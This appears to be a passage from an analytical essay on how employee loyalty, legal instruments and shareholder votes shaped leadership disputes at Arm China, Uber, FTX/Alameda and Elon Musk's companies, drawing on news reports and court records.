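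Arm and Hopu, the main shareholders, both supported Allen Wu's dismissal, but he was still the registered legal representative and held the company seal. Arm China announced that its leadership had not changed and, according to TechNode's *Arm China defies UK parent to keep CEO* (2020), described itself as an independent legal entity. Wu remained in charge for almost 23 months.

On 29 April 2022 Arm and the other main shareholders announced that Liu Renchen and Eric Chen would replace Allen Wu as joint chief executives of Arm China. Shenzhen authorities had registered Liu as the legal representative and issued him a new seal and business licence. Staff then published an open letter opposing the change (Clarke, 2022, *ARM China staff post open letter pledging loyalty to Allen Wu*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*, 430 employees had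 apparently signed it. Wu also disputed the registration but did not get his job back.

The order of events helps separate the effect of the staff's support from that of the seal. Allen Wu stayed in charge while he had the seal and the registration, even though the directors and main shareholders opposed him. After the authorities transferred both to Liu, Wu lost control despite the 430 signatures supporting him. Some of the signatories may not have been sincere. In 2020 Arm had accused Wu of creating "a culture of fear and confusion" among employees, the South China Morning Post reported. Arm was his opponent, so this is weak evidence on its own, but support for him was not unanimous, since some employees backed the whistleblower.

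The seal would have been much less useful if the staff had refused to work for him. Many may have kept working without any personal loyalty to him, because the public register named him as the person entitled to act for the company. The board's decision and the official registration pointed to different people, so a dismissed leader could still draw on what Weber called legal authority. Employees who wanted to obey the rules could not easily tell whose orders to follow.

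In December 2023 Arm was still recovering from the long dispute, according to Fortune's *Arm lays off over 70 software engineers in China* (2023), although American restrictions on technology exports were also hurting its Chinese operations.

### The Uber petition

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on the night of 20–21 June 2017 after five major shareholders demanded it. The ride-hailing company had been in trouble since February, when Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote that her manager had sexually harassed her and that human resources had protected him. Uber hired lawyers to investigate its workplace, and dismissed more than 20 people after staff complaints. Kalanick was already on leave when he resigned, and a committee of executives was running the company.

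Within two days, more than 1,000 employees had asked the board to bring him back "in an operational role", though not necessarily as chief executive. Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* estimated that they were nearly 10 percent of the staff. In the letter, reprinted in BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*, the signatories claimed that more than 1,100 full-time employees had responded in less than 12 hours. Some may have signed under pressure, because managers circulated the petition, according to TechSpot's *Over 1000 Uber employees sign petition*, and employees had to log in with their Uber credentials to do so.

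Even so, the signatories expressed strong feelings. One wrote that "Uber is TK and TK is Uber", using Kalanick's initials. But the letter did not threaten resignations, so the directors risked little by ignoring it. A strike by the signatories would not have stopped the service immediately, since Uber treated its drivers as independent contractors and most of the office staff had not signed.

Customers were more likely to welcome Kalanick's departure than to campaign for his return. Fu and Jenkins (2017), in *Uber Customers Who Quit Over Bad Publicity Will Likely Return*, reported a poll of people who had recently stopped using the service. Nearly 30 percent said removing Kalanick would make them most likely to come back, second only to lower prices, at 35 percent. People do not always do what they tell pollsters, but the result gave the directors a commercial reason to keep him out. One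 of Uber's venture investors did support the petition.

The five investors who wanted him to leave had far more power. The New York Times reported that they held about 40 percent of the votes. Kalanick still had a seat on the board, shares with extra votes and the right to fill two empty board seats, over which one of the investors, Benchmark, sued him. In August the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, who ran the travel company Expedia, as chief executive, and in September Kalanick filled the two seats. In October the directors agreed to end the extra voting rights as part of a deal with the Japanese investor SoftBank. Kalanick's remaining influence came from his seats and shares and did not depend on staff support.

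The petition may also have failed because it came after Kalanick had agreed to resign, when employees could no longer strengthen his position in the negotiations with the investors. If he had refused to resign and the same people had threatened to leave, the directors might have taken them more seriously, although 10 percent of the staff would still have been a much smaller threat than the 97 percent at OpenAI.

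### Numbers, leverage and votes

| | NVC Lighting, 2012 | NVC Lighting, 2014 | Arm China, 2020–22 | Uber, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff involved | Workers at two plants and an office; share unknown | Some of about 2,000 at Wanzhou; at most 23 percent of staff | 430 apparent signatories in 2022; share unknown | More than 1,000, nearly 10 percent |
| Power to stop operations | Could halt the production of light fittings | Helped close part of the business for over two months | Possible if most staff refused to work, but they threatened no strike in 2022 | Very little without the drivers and the other office staff |
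| Outside allies | Distributors, most suppliers and later a new investor | The previous year's investor was now an opponent | The main shareholders opposed him | One venture investor |
| Votes and legal instruments | Wu was the largest shareholder but did not control the board | Wang's company held 27 percent, and shareholders removed Wu | The board had the votes; Allen Wu had the seal and registration until 2022 | Investors demanding his exit held about 40 percent of the votes |
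| Outcome | Returned as chief executive after almost eight months | Stayed out | Remained for almost 23 months, then lost control | Did not return as chief executive |

NVC is the most useful comparison because both disputes involved the same company and leader. In 2014 Wu still had workers who would occupy a plant for him, but he no longer had an investor willing to put him back in charge. The change in the investor's position therefore seems to have mattered more than any change in the workers' loyalty. The comparison is imperfect because the workers' support may also have weakened, and the accusations against Wu were more serious by 2014.

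The proportion of staff involved is a poor guide to the result unless we also know what they could withhold. A few hundred workers striking at a key factory may do more damage than a thousand office workers who sign a letter and keep working. But NVC's 2012 strike shows that even severe disruption may not be enough if the directors are willing to bear the losses. Market Basket's owners could end their losses by selling to Arthur T., while NVC's directors held out until Wang bought in. Wang's shares allowed him to help bring Wu Changjiang back, and also gave him the votes to help remove Wu the following year.

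## FTX and Alameda: insiders who knew and stayed

Staff at NVC, Arm China and Uber campaigned to keep a leader or bring one back, but in 2018 senior staff at Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm in Berkeley, California, tried to remove their chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. They failed and left. Some of those who stayed later helped him take billions of dollars from customers of his next company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

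### The 2018 departures

Bankman-Fried started Alameda in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members "earn to give" by taking highly paid jobs and donating much of their pay. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, almost all the early staff belonged to the movement, and the founders planned to donate half the profits.

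Within months, several colleagues had lost confidence in Bankman-Fried. They could not tell how much money the firm had, because it mixed trading capital with operating cash and kept poor records. He rejected stricter controls, arguing that they would slow trading, according to Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting. Early executives also believed he had agreed to keep only 40 percent of Alameda, but he had registered himself as its sole owner.

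In early April 2018, four Alameda executives called Sam Bankman-Fried into a conference room, offered to buy him out if he resigned, and said they would quit if he refused. He recorded the offer in his notes as $1 million. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He left without answering and refused the next day. The four then resigned along with roughly half of Alameda's 30 employees, TIME reported. Fox Business reported that about a dozen less experienced people remained. The two accounts agree if TIME's half excludes the four executives, in which case about 19 people left.

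Their exit hurt the firm. Some investors withdrew their money, and Alameda's assets, which had passed $100 million early that year, fell to about $30 million. But Alameda had no independent board that could choose between Bankman-Fried and his managers. He owned the firm, so he could accept the losses and keep running it with the staff who stayed.

Mac Aulay and several colleagues who left also warned three prominent effective altruists: Will MacAskill, the philosopher who had persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn to give; Nick Beckstead, who later ran his charitable fund; and Holden Karnofsky, a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Some also told Alameda's investors, but nobody went to a regulator. The trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism considered the allegations and took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.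 Bankman-Fried sat on the centre's board at the time and left in 2019.

The warnings were hard to act on. DL News' *‘Manipulative’ SBF led Alameda’s co-founder to quit in 2018* reports that Mac Aulay attributed her departure to "100 small things". OpenAI's directors later also described a pattern with no single decisive incident. None of the former employees who spoke to TIME said they had reported a specific crime, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after those employees had left. Bankman-Fried said the group had left because of personal disputes and low productivity.

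Some employees who left thought worse of Bankman-Fried than others did. One of TIME's sources recalled him threatening, "I could destroy you." But in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, another employee who quit that spring says Bankman-Fried did not mind being criticized to potential recruits, and that the severance agreement did not bar disparaging him. This employee thought he was a bad chief executive but had a better opinion of him than TIME's sources did.

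The departures probably made the remaining staff trust Bankman-Fried more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review* (2023), his review of Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite*, describes two of the disputes that led to the split. Alameda had lost track of about $4 million of the cryptocurrency Ripple, and Bankman-Fried saw no need to tell investors because he thought it would probably turn up. He had also left an automated trading program running unwatched while he slept. After the managers left, the program made money and an exchange found the missing Ripple. Staff who had stayed could reasonably feel that his critics had been too timid. Mowshowitz, who had worked with Bankman-Fried at the trading firm Jane Street, thinks Bankman-Fried had been lucky.

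According to Mowshowitz, Bankman-Fried decided to hire fewer effective altruists, who would not give him the personal loyalty he wanted. He moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a small group of allies. This was selection for loyalty, which means hiring, promoting, dismissing or driving out staff so that those who remain are likely to support the leader. Much of the selection at Alameda happened because critics chose to leave, as Hirschman's most demanding railway customers had. Bankman-Fried wrote that their departure had made the company "significantly more cooperative, happier, and more productive".

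### How Alameda drew on customers' deposits

FTX opened in spring 2019. Its customers deposited dollars or cryptocurrency to trade, and Bankman-Fried assured them that their money was safe. He controlled both FTX and Alameda. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could trade.

FTX's software limited ordinary customers' debts by automatically selling a borrower's collateral if it lost too much value. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written exceptions for Alameda into the code. Alameda could have a negative balance and draw on a $65 billion line of credit, according to the judgment on Bankman-Fried's appeal, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026). It was also exempt from automatic liquidation. FTX had nowhere near $65 billion of its own to lend, so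 when Alameda withdrew more than it had deposited, the money could come from other customers. Some customers who thought they were paying FTX also sent dollars directly to Alameda's bank account.

FTX defrauded customers by telling them it was keeping their money safe while Alameda spent it on investments, loan repayments, political donations and property. Extending credit to a market maker is not fraud in itself. At sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

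Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2022, and Alameda's lenders recalled some of their loans. Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### What Wang, Ellison and Singh knew

Wang, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh were all at Alameda during the 2018 dispute and stayed. Wang, a childhood friend and university roommate of Bankman-Fried, knew about the special privileges from the beginning because he had helped create them. By June 2022 he had calculated that Alameda owed FTX about $11 billion. He told the jury he had understood that using customers' money this way was "wrong" because they had not agreed to it. He also said that Bankman-Fried made the final decision when the two disagreed.

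Ellison had worked at Jane Street and was at times in a relationship with Bankman-Fried. She became joint head of Alameda in 2021. That autumn she warned him that if he invested another $3 billion and the market fell, Alameda might be unable to repay its lenders without using FTX customers' money. He went ahead. When the lenders wanted their money back in June 2022, she repaid them from customers' funds and sent one lender a false balance sheet. She testified that he had told her to do both. She had prepared seven versions of the balance sheet for him to choose from.

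Singh, FTX's head of engineering, was a school friend of Bankman-Fried's younger brother. He had worked on the code that let Alameda's balance go negative, but he testified that he learned only in September 2022 that it had borrowed about $13 billion. He said Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" when they discussed it. Singh wanted to resign because he knew he was "participating in something heinously criminal", but he stayed until the collapse. He had also falsified FTX's revenue figures at Bankman-Fried's direction and helped hide that customers' money was paying for political donations in his name.

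Singh may have known earlier than he said. Ellison explained the collapse to Alameda's staff on 9 November 2022 and, in a secret recording of that talk, said that in June she had discussed using customers' money with Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh. Singh might have heard about the repayments without understanding how large they were or whose money was involved. But he had a reason to prefer the later date, which shortened the time he had knowingly taken part.

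All three pleaded guilty and testified under cooperation agreements, which gave them a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. The recording is stronger evidence against him, because Ellison had not yet made a deal with prosecutors. Christian Drappi, an engineer who was at the meeting, testified that when staff asked who had decided to repay the loans with customers' money, Ellison named Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had not defrauded anyone, had learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX only in October 2022, and had believed Alameda's assets would cover it. The jury convicted him on all seven counts.

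### Complaints and settlements

A few employees outside this group noticed the special privileges. On 5 May 2022 Jim Outen of LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX owned, wrote that there were places in the code "where Alameda gets special treatment". His supervisor, the chief risk officer Julie Schoening, replied that FTX had looser rules because it was based in the Bahamas, but that "we should clean up this sort of stuff", according to PYMNTS's *FTX Workers Knew of Alameda ‘Backdoor’ Long Before Collapse*.

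Schoening told her boss, Zach Dexter, who discussed it with Singh. Nobody fixed the problem, and the company dismissed her that August. CoinDesk's *FTX Employees Knew About the Backdoor to Alameda Months Before Collapse* (2023) mentions suggestions that she had annoyed her bosses by raising it, but accounts of why she was dismissed conflict. The employees had reported the problem to their managers, as companies usually ask staff to do, but their report ended up with Singh, one of the few people who had worked on the code.

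FTX paid other critics to settle their claims. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), an independent review for the bankruptcy court, describes settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. FTX kept no record of complaints, so the law firm Quinn Emanuel found them by going through severance agreements. Cleary identified six of the whistleblowers only by number.

| Complainant | Main allegations | What happened |
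|---|---|---|
| 1, employee of FTX's American exchange | Market manipulation and insider trading | $1.8 million after less than two months at a salary of $200,000 a year |
| 2, lawyer at Alameda | Poor governance and handling customers' money without a licence | Dismissed, then paid $2 million after less than three months' work |
| 3, compliance employee | Weak controls against money laundering | Dismissed after three months, then paid about three times the annual salary |
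| 4, executive at the American exchange | Misleading regulators and investors | Told to apologize to Bankman-Fried; resigned with a settlement worth over $16 million |
| 5, not described | Mixing customers' funds with the company's, and market manipulation | Settled after the bankruptcy |
| 6, not described | Market manipulation and hiding a relationship with Alameda | Offered $200,000, but had not settled when FTX went bankrupt |

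FTX also hired the first complainant's lawyers under a five-year agreement that paid more than $200,000 a month. By the time of the bankruptcy, the lawyers had produced one three-page memo.

Some complainants may have been wrong, or may not have suffered retaliation. Two law firms later concluded that the company was justified in dismissing the fifth complainant for inappropriate conduct. But Quinn Emanuel found that FTX's lawyers had not properly investigated any of the complaints. Daniel Friedberg, a senior in-house lawyer, handled most of the settlements, with help from colleagues and from Bankman-Fried's father. FTX's new managers sued Friedberg in 2023, alleging among other things that he had received shares and other pay in exchange for his loyalty.

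The payments made it less likely that one complaint would lead to others. A public accusation by the second or fourth complainant might have prompted colleagues to share what they knew. A large private settlement gave the complainant a reason to say nothing more, while other employees saw only that someone had left.

### How secrecy kept the workforce out

Cleary accepted that a small group of executives carried out the core fraud. He relied heavily on Sullivan & Cromwell, FTX's bankruptcy lawyers, who had also worked for the company before it collapsed, so his conclusion is not fully independent. But prosecutors had reached a similar view, and the nine legal and compliance employees whom Quinn Emanuel interviewed appeared largely isolated from the misconduct.

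Several people knew part of what was going on. Ryne Miller, the top lawyer at FTX's American exchange, learned in summer 2022 that Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation. Can Sun, who headed the legal department at the international company, learned this in August or September. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Miller knew Alameda was spending customers' money. Sun testified that he did not know the exemption allowed Alameda to withdraw customers' money until Singh told him on 7 November. The exemption could look like a questionable favour to a market maker to someone who had not seen Alameda's debts. To recognize the fraud, that person also had to know that Alameda had used its privileges to take customers' deposits.

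Poor records made it harder to put these facts together. Fortune (2023) reported that FTX's executives did not have a complete list of their employees. They often used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. One outside law firm produced 144 of its Signal chats with FTX employees, but only 18 still contained any messages, according to Protos' *We read the 230-page investigation into FTX so you don’t have to*.

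Secrecy therefore disabled several checks at once. An engineer cannot refuse to make a transfer that someone else makes without telling them. In the threshold model, a compliance officer might be willing to resign if ten colleagues did, but cannot learn that ten would if each worried employee complains separately to the same few executives. FTX may have employed hundreds of people who would have objected, but only those who knew about the fraud could act as a check on it. The others even made the fraud easier to sustain, because they could sincerely tell customers that their money was safe.

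Some staff resigned soon after they found out. In the last days before the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried asked Sun to find legal justifications for the missing money. Sun told him the facts did not support any, and resigned the next day. Drappi quit within a day of Ellison's meeting. Both refused to protect a leader, but by then FTX was collapsing and they had much less to lose by leaving. Nobody knows how many employees would have resigned in 2021, when the company was growing fast and their shares seemed valuable.

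### The sentences, the appeal and the pardon request

In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Bitcoin Magazine reports that Ellison received two years and was released in January 2026 after serving 14 months. Wang and Singh avoided prison, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried Loses Appeal of Conviction for FTX Fraud* (Van Voris and Benny-Morrison, 2026). Ryan Salame, who ran FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, did not testify for the prosecution. He pleaded guilty to conspiracies involving political donations and an unlicensed money-transfer business, and Kaplan sentenced him to seven and a half years. Ellison had told the jury that Bankman-Fried particularly valued Salame's loyalty.

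On 12 June 2026 three appeal judges unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence. He had argued that Kaplan unfairly stopped him from showing that his investments could eventually have repaid everyone. Parker, who wrote the opinion, rejected this, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision that fraud does not require intent to cause the victim a net financial loss. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* notes that Kaplan had already refused a separate request for a new trial in April, in which Bankman-Fried claimed that prosecutors had threatened Singh. Kaplan found that he had no newly discovered evidence. Bankman-Fried could still ask the full appeals court to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried Loses Appeal of Conviction for FTX Fraud* (2026).

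Bankman-Fried has also applied for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which would restore rights such as voting but leave the conviction in place (Delouya, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon*). President Trump had said in January that he would not pardon him.

### Whether they stayed for money or for the mission

The simplest explanation for why the insiders stayed is that they were getting rich. Wang owned 10 percent of Alameda and 17 percent of FTX, which investors valued at $32 billion at its peak. Singh had a smaller stake in FTX. In October 2022, after he learned how much Alameda owed, he used a company loan to buy a $3.7 million house. The purchase is strong evidence of ordinary complicity, because it didn't benefit FTX's customers or charity. Ellison is harder to explain this way, because she received millions of dollars in bonuses but had no ownership stake in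 Alameda, the company she ran.

Earning to give makes it harder to tell whether someone wants money for themselves or for a cause. Someone who plans to donate a fortune still wants to make one, and may never feel they have enough, because another donation could always do more good. TIME reported that Bankman-Fried's charitable fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months of 2022. The insiders could therefore believe they were serving the mission while enriching themselves.

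Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that moral beliefs mattered. She said Bankman-Fried rejected fixed rules against lying and stealing and thought people should do whatever produced the most benefit overall. Working for him, she said, had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". Her hope for a lighter sentence gave her a reason to present herself as his pupil, but her account of gradually getting used to dishonesty is plausible. The false balance sheet fits well with what researchers call unethical pro-organizational behavior, which is wrongdoing that an employee commits to benefit the organization or its leaders.

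Commitment to earning to give cannot explain the fraud by itself. The managers who quit in 2018 shared that commitment, and they left partly over concerns about Bankman-Fried's ethics. The people who stayed had less experience and probably trusted his judgement more. The mission may have helped the insiders justify what they did, but they also had to believe that he knew better than the people who had left.

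Friendship would have made it harder to report Bankman-Fried. For a time he, Ellison, Wang, Singh and several colleagues lived together in a penthouse in the Bahamas. Anyone who went to the authorities would have lost their job, their home and most of their friends at once. Fear of these losses is hard to separate from personal loyalty, but Singh testified that much of his early admiration for Bankman-Fried had worn off. By September 2022, loyalty was probably not the main reason he stayed.

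Fear probably became more important over time. Singh said Bankman-Fried had always intimidated him, and Ellison described dreading exposure and feeling relieved when it came. They also had reason to fear the consequences of their own actions. After Ellison sent the false balance sheet, she could not report the fraud without confessing to part of it.

The insiders also had some hope of repaying the money before anyone noticed. If the truth comes out today, customers lose an amount *L*. If the insiders keep the secret, they have a chance *p* of repaying everything, but if they fail, customers lose a larger amount *M*. The expected loss from secrecy is (1 − *p*)*M*, which is less than *L* whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *L*/*M*. If *L* is $8 billion and *M* is $10 billion, secrecy appears better for customers if *p* is above 20 percent. A selfish insider would accept an even lower chance of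 success to stay out of prison.

This reasoning is dangerous because it could persuade someone who sincerely wanted to help the customers. The insiders were estimating *p* themselves and had strong motives to be optimistic, and the customers had never agreed to the gamble. Kaplan also told the jury that, in law, an honest belief that the victims would eventually benefit did not excuse deceiving them to take their money, even temporarily.

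Ellison, at least, seems to have taken part in the fraud mainly because she believed in the mission and trusted Bankman-Fried. Money, fear and the hope of repayment better explain why she, Wang and Singh all stayed through the autumn of 2022. Any loyalty they still felt soon ended. Ellison and Wang pleaded guilty in December, less than six weeks after the bankruptcy, and Singh followed in February. Prosecutors could offer them a chance of leniency, which nobody inside FTX could.

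## Elon Musk's companies: selecting a workforce for commitment to the leader

When Sam Bankman-Fried's critics left Alameda in 2018, average support for him among the staff rose at once, before he had changed anyone's mind. The same can happen in much larger companies. Elon Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought the social network Twitter in October 2022, and started the AI company xAI in 2023. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that xAI merged with Twitter and then with SpaceX, so Tesla is now the only one of the four outside SpaceX. At each of the four, critics or senior colleagues of Musk have left or lost their jobs.

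### How support rises when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 60 support the leader and 40 do not. Over a year, 6 supporters and 20 doubters leave. That leaves 54 supporters and 20 doubters, so support has risen from 60 to 73 percent even though none of the remaining employees has changed their mind. A leader who saw only the two percentages might think he had won people over.

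The ratio of supporters to doubters starts at 60 to 40, or 1.5. If a fraction *a* of supporters and a fraction *d* of doubters stay, the ratio is multiplied by *a*/*d*. Here *a* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5, so the new ratio is 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7. A second year with the same retention rates would raise it to 4.86, or 83 percent support.

New recruits can weaken the effect or strengthen it. If the company fills the 26 vacancies with people who support the leader at the original rate of 60 percent, support after the first year is about 70 percent. But if doubters have heard about the departures and don't apply, all 26 recruits may be supporters, and support rises to 80 percent. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations come to contain similar people because of this combination of who applies, whom they hire and who leaves.

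The number of departures alone is weak evidence of selection for loyalty, which requires doubters to leave at a higher rate than supporters. If a company with 60 supporters and 40 doubters dismissed half of each group, support would still be 60 percent. Measuring those rates requires asking the same people for their views before and after the departures. Nobody appears to have published such a survey for any of Musk's companies, so the evidence consists of who left and what the company had asked of them.

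A board has reason to care whether employees support a leader because he persuaded them or because the workforce was selected for its support. Persuaded employees may have heard the case against him and rejected it, whereas selection removes the people who would have made that case to the board.

### Twitter's ultimatum

Musk dismissed Twitter's top executives as soon as he bought the company. On 4 November 2022 he laid off half of its 7,500 full-time employees, according to WHYY's *Twitter employees quit in droves after Elon Musk’s ultimatum passes*. Neowin reported that he also dismissed employees who had criticized him in tweets and internal messages. In mid-November he told the remaining staff by email that they would need to be "extremely hardcore" and should expect long days. Anyone who wanted to stay had to click "yes" on an online form by 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 17 November. Everyone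 else would leave with three months' pay.

| When | Full-time employees |
|---|---|
| October 2022, before the layoffs | About 7,500 |
| 4 November, after the layoffs | About 3,750 |
| 17 November, before the deadline | About 2,900 |
| January 2023 | About 2,300, according to Musk |
| April 2023 | About 1,500, according to Musk |

*Elon Musk's 'hardcore' Twitter culture is backfiring* (Wagner and Alba, 2022) cites sources who said that many more people refused than Musk had expected. Nobody outside the company could count them at the time. WSVN reported that hundreds had signalled on Twitter's internal message board that they were leaving, and the New York Times later reported about 1,200 resignations. That would have left about 1,700 people, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's figure for January.

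The effect on support for Musk depends on who resigned. Suppose half of the 2,900 supported him and 1,200 resigned. Support among the remaining 1,700 would be 85 percent if only doubters left, and still 50 percent if supporters and doubters left at the same rate. The actual figure was probably somewhere in between, because people who dislike a new owner have an extra reason to take three months' pay and leave.

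The layoffs of 4 November are weak evidence of selection for loyalty. Snopes (2022) notes that Musk said Twitter had to cut costs or face bankruptcy, and nobody could have sorted several thousand strangers by their opinion of him in a week. The ultimatum did select for attitude, but mostly for willingness to work long hours. A parent of young children might have admired Musk and still refused. Someone who disliked him might have accepted because they had no other offer, or because they held an H-1B work visa, which normally gives a dismissed worker 60 days to find another employer. Severance pay also made leaving most attractive to people who could quickly get another job. Some of those who stayed were therefore committed to the new Twitter, while others stayed because they needed the job or the visa.

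The dismissal of critics is more direct evidence of selection for commitment, because people were dismissed over what they had said about Musk. But the dismissals removed only people who had spoken, and gave everyone else a reason to be careful. Dismissing critics makes a workforce quieter straight away, but makes it more loyal only if the doubters who stayed silent also leave.

Within a week of the ultimatum, Prakash (2022) reported that Twitter had laid off some of the people who had accepted it. Dismissing them so soon would have been odd if Musk had mainly wanted loyal employees, so cutting costs or judging people's work must still have mattered to him.

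The prospect of mass resignations restrained Musk slightly. On the day of the deadline, he relaxed his demand that nearly everyone work from an office. But Twitter's staff had much less power over him than OpenAI's staff had over its directors a year later. Musk had dissolved Twitter's board and made himself the sole director, so employees could not ask anyone to overrule him. Twitter's software was also built by then, and the service kept running with a fraction of the people who had built it.

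### SpaceX and the open letter

In June 2022 a group of engineers circulated an open letter at SpaceX. They called Musk's behaviour on Twitter "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" and asked executives to distance the company from his posts and enforce its policy against harassment. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*, the next day SpaceX fired four of the people who wrote the letter, and within weeks it fired four more who had admitted helping to draft it.

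SpaceX told the first four employees it dismissed that the reason was their part in "conceiving, writing, and distributing" the letter. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told staff that the letter had made employees "feel uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied". Some colleagues may well have resented being asked to sign, much as some OpenAI staff complained of pressure to sign the letter supporting Altman. But Shotwell's explanation does not account well for dismissing people who had only helped draft the letter.

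Eight dismissals could hardly change average opinion at a company with more than 10,000 employees. If 60 percent of 10,000 people support a leader, removing eight doubters raises support to only 60.05 percent. The dismissals could matter much more in Granovetter's threshold model, because the eight were the ones willing to act first. In 2025, Market Basket's directors used the same tactic against a leader's supporters by suspending two of Arthur T.'s senior lieutenants.

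The engineers had not asked anyone to remove Musk, and they argued partly from the company's interests. This looks like the combination of organizational identification and employee voice that Hirschman hoped loyalty would produce. SpaceX therefore lost people who were attached to the company, and their former colleagues learned that such attachment would not protect them if they criticized its leader.

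The legal dispute has lasted more than four years without a decision on whether the dismissals were lawful. In November 2022 the engineers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions. In January 2024 one of its regional directors accused SpaceX of illegally interrogating, surveilling and retaliating against workers, as Eidelson and Grush (2024) reported. SpaceX sued the agency the next day, arguing that its structure was unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court halted the agency's proceedings.

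SpaceX also argued that it belonged under the Railway Labor Act, a 1926 law that covers railways and airlines. A different agency, the National Mediation Board, oversees labour relations under that law. The engineers objected that Congress never extended the law to space travel, but the board agreed with SpaceX in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), reasoning that rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners on their way to space and that SpaceX offers launches to anyone able to pay. On 9 February 2026 the NLRB dismissed its complaint for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether SpaceX had broken the law (Labor Relations Update, 2026).

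The Railway Labor Act makes it harder for SpaceX employees to form a union and much harder for them to strike, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Mediation Board's Memo Shifts SpaceX's Labor Landscape* (2026). They can still resign together, but a walkout like the one that brought back Market Basket's chief executive in 2014 would now carry more legal risk.

The engineers have done better in a separate lawsuit, filed in June 2024. It accuses SpaceX and Musk of retaliation and wrongful termination, and the company of sexual harassment and discrimination. The engineers had all signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that a 2022 law on sexual harassment disputes overrides those agreements. The dissenting judge thought the ruling would let workers escape arbitration by using "the magic words".

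The engineers claim that Musk personally ordered the dismissals. SpaceX denies the allegations (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*), and no court has tested them. If the case goes to trial, other employees will be able to hear the evidence. Private arbitration would probably have kept it from them, as FTX's settlements kept evidence from FTX employees.

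### Public critics at Tesla

Matthew LaBrot, a manager who trained Tesla's sales and delivery teams, set up a website called Tesla Employees Against Elon in late April 2025. He blamed Musk for the company's falling sales and wanted him replaced. Tesla dismissed him three days later, according to *Tesla employee fired after saying, ‘The problem is Elon’* (Ferris, 2025), though other reports say one day. LaBrot said the website was the reason. Tesla did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether he was right.

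LaBrot had expected to lose what he called his "dream job". He wrote, "I believe in Tesla's mission more than I fear its CEO". In this rare case, belief in a mission clearly conflicted with personal loyalty to the leader. He thought Musk was harming the mission and objected even though it meant losing his job, which is how someone motivated mainly by the mission should behave.

A second manager, Jared Ottmann, lost his job earlier that year after publicly criticizing a joke Musk had made about Nazis (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla manager who spoke up against Elon Musk's Nazi joke*). Two dismissals in a workforce of more than 100,000 are too few to show a policy of selecting for loyalty, and most companies would dismiss a manager who ran a public campaign against the chief executive. Tesla's treatment of employees who raised the same doubts privately would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely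 learn about such cases.

LaBrot's colleagues could also react to his dismissal in ways that required no loyalty to Musk. Those who agreed with him learned that saying so was risky, while those who thought the website had hurt sales may have been glad to see him go.

### xAI loses its founding team

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders, most of them experienced AI researchers. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of the founding team had left by 11 February 2026. Nine of the 11 had gone by mid-March, and the last two had reportedly left by the end of the month (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). One of those two was Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider described as Musk's "right-hand operator".

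These departures are poor evidence that Musk keeps loyal people and drives out the rest, because people can leave a company without turning against its leader. Musk had recruited the co-founders himself, and some left on good terms. *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) reports that both co-founders who announced their departures that week spoke positively of their time at xAI, and that one, Jimmy Ba, thanked Musk. The thanks may not be fully sincere, since someone who hopes to work with Musk again or to sell shares in his company has a reason to be polite.

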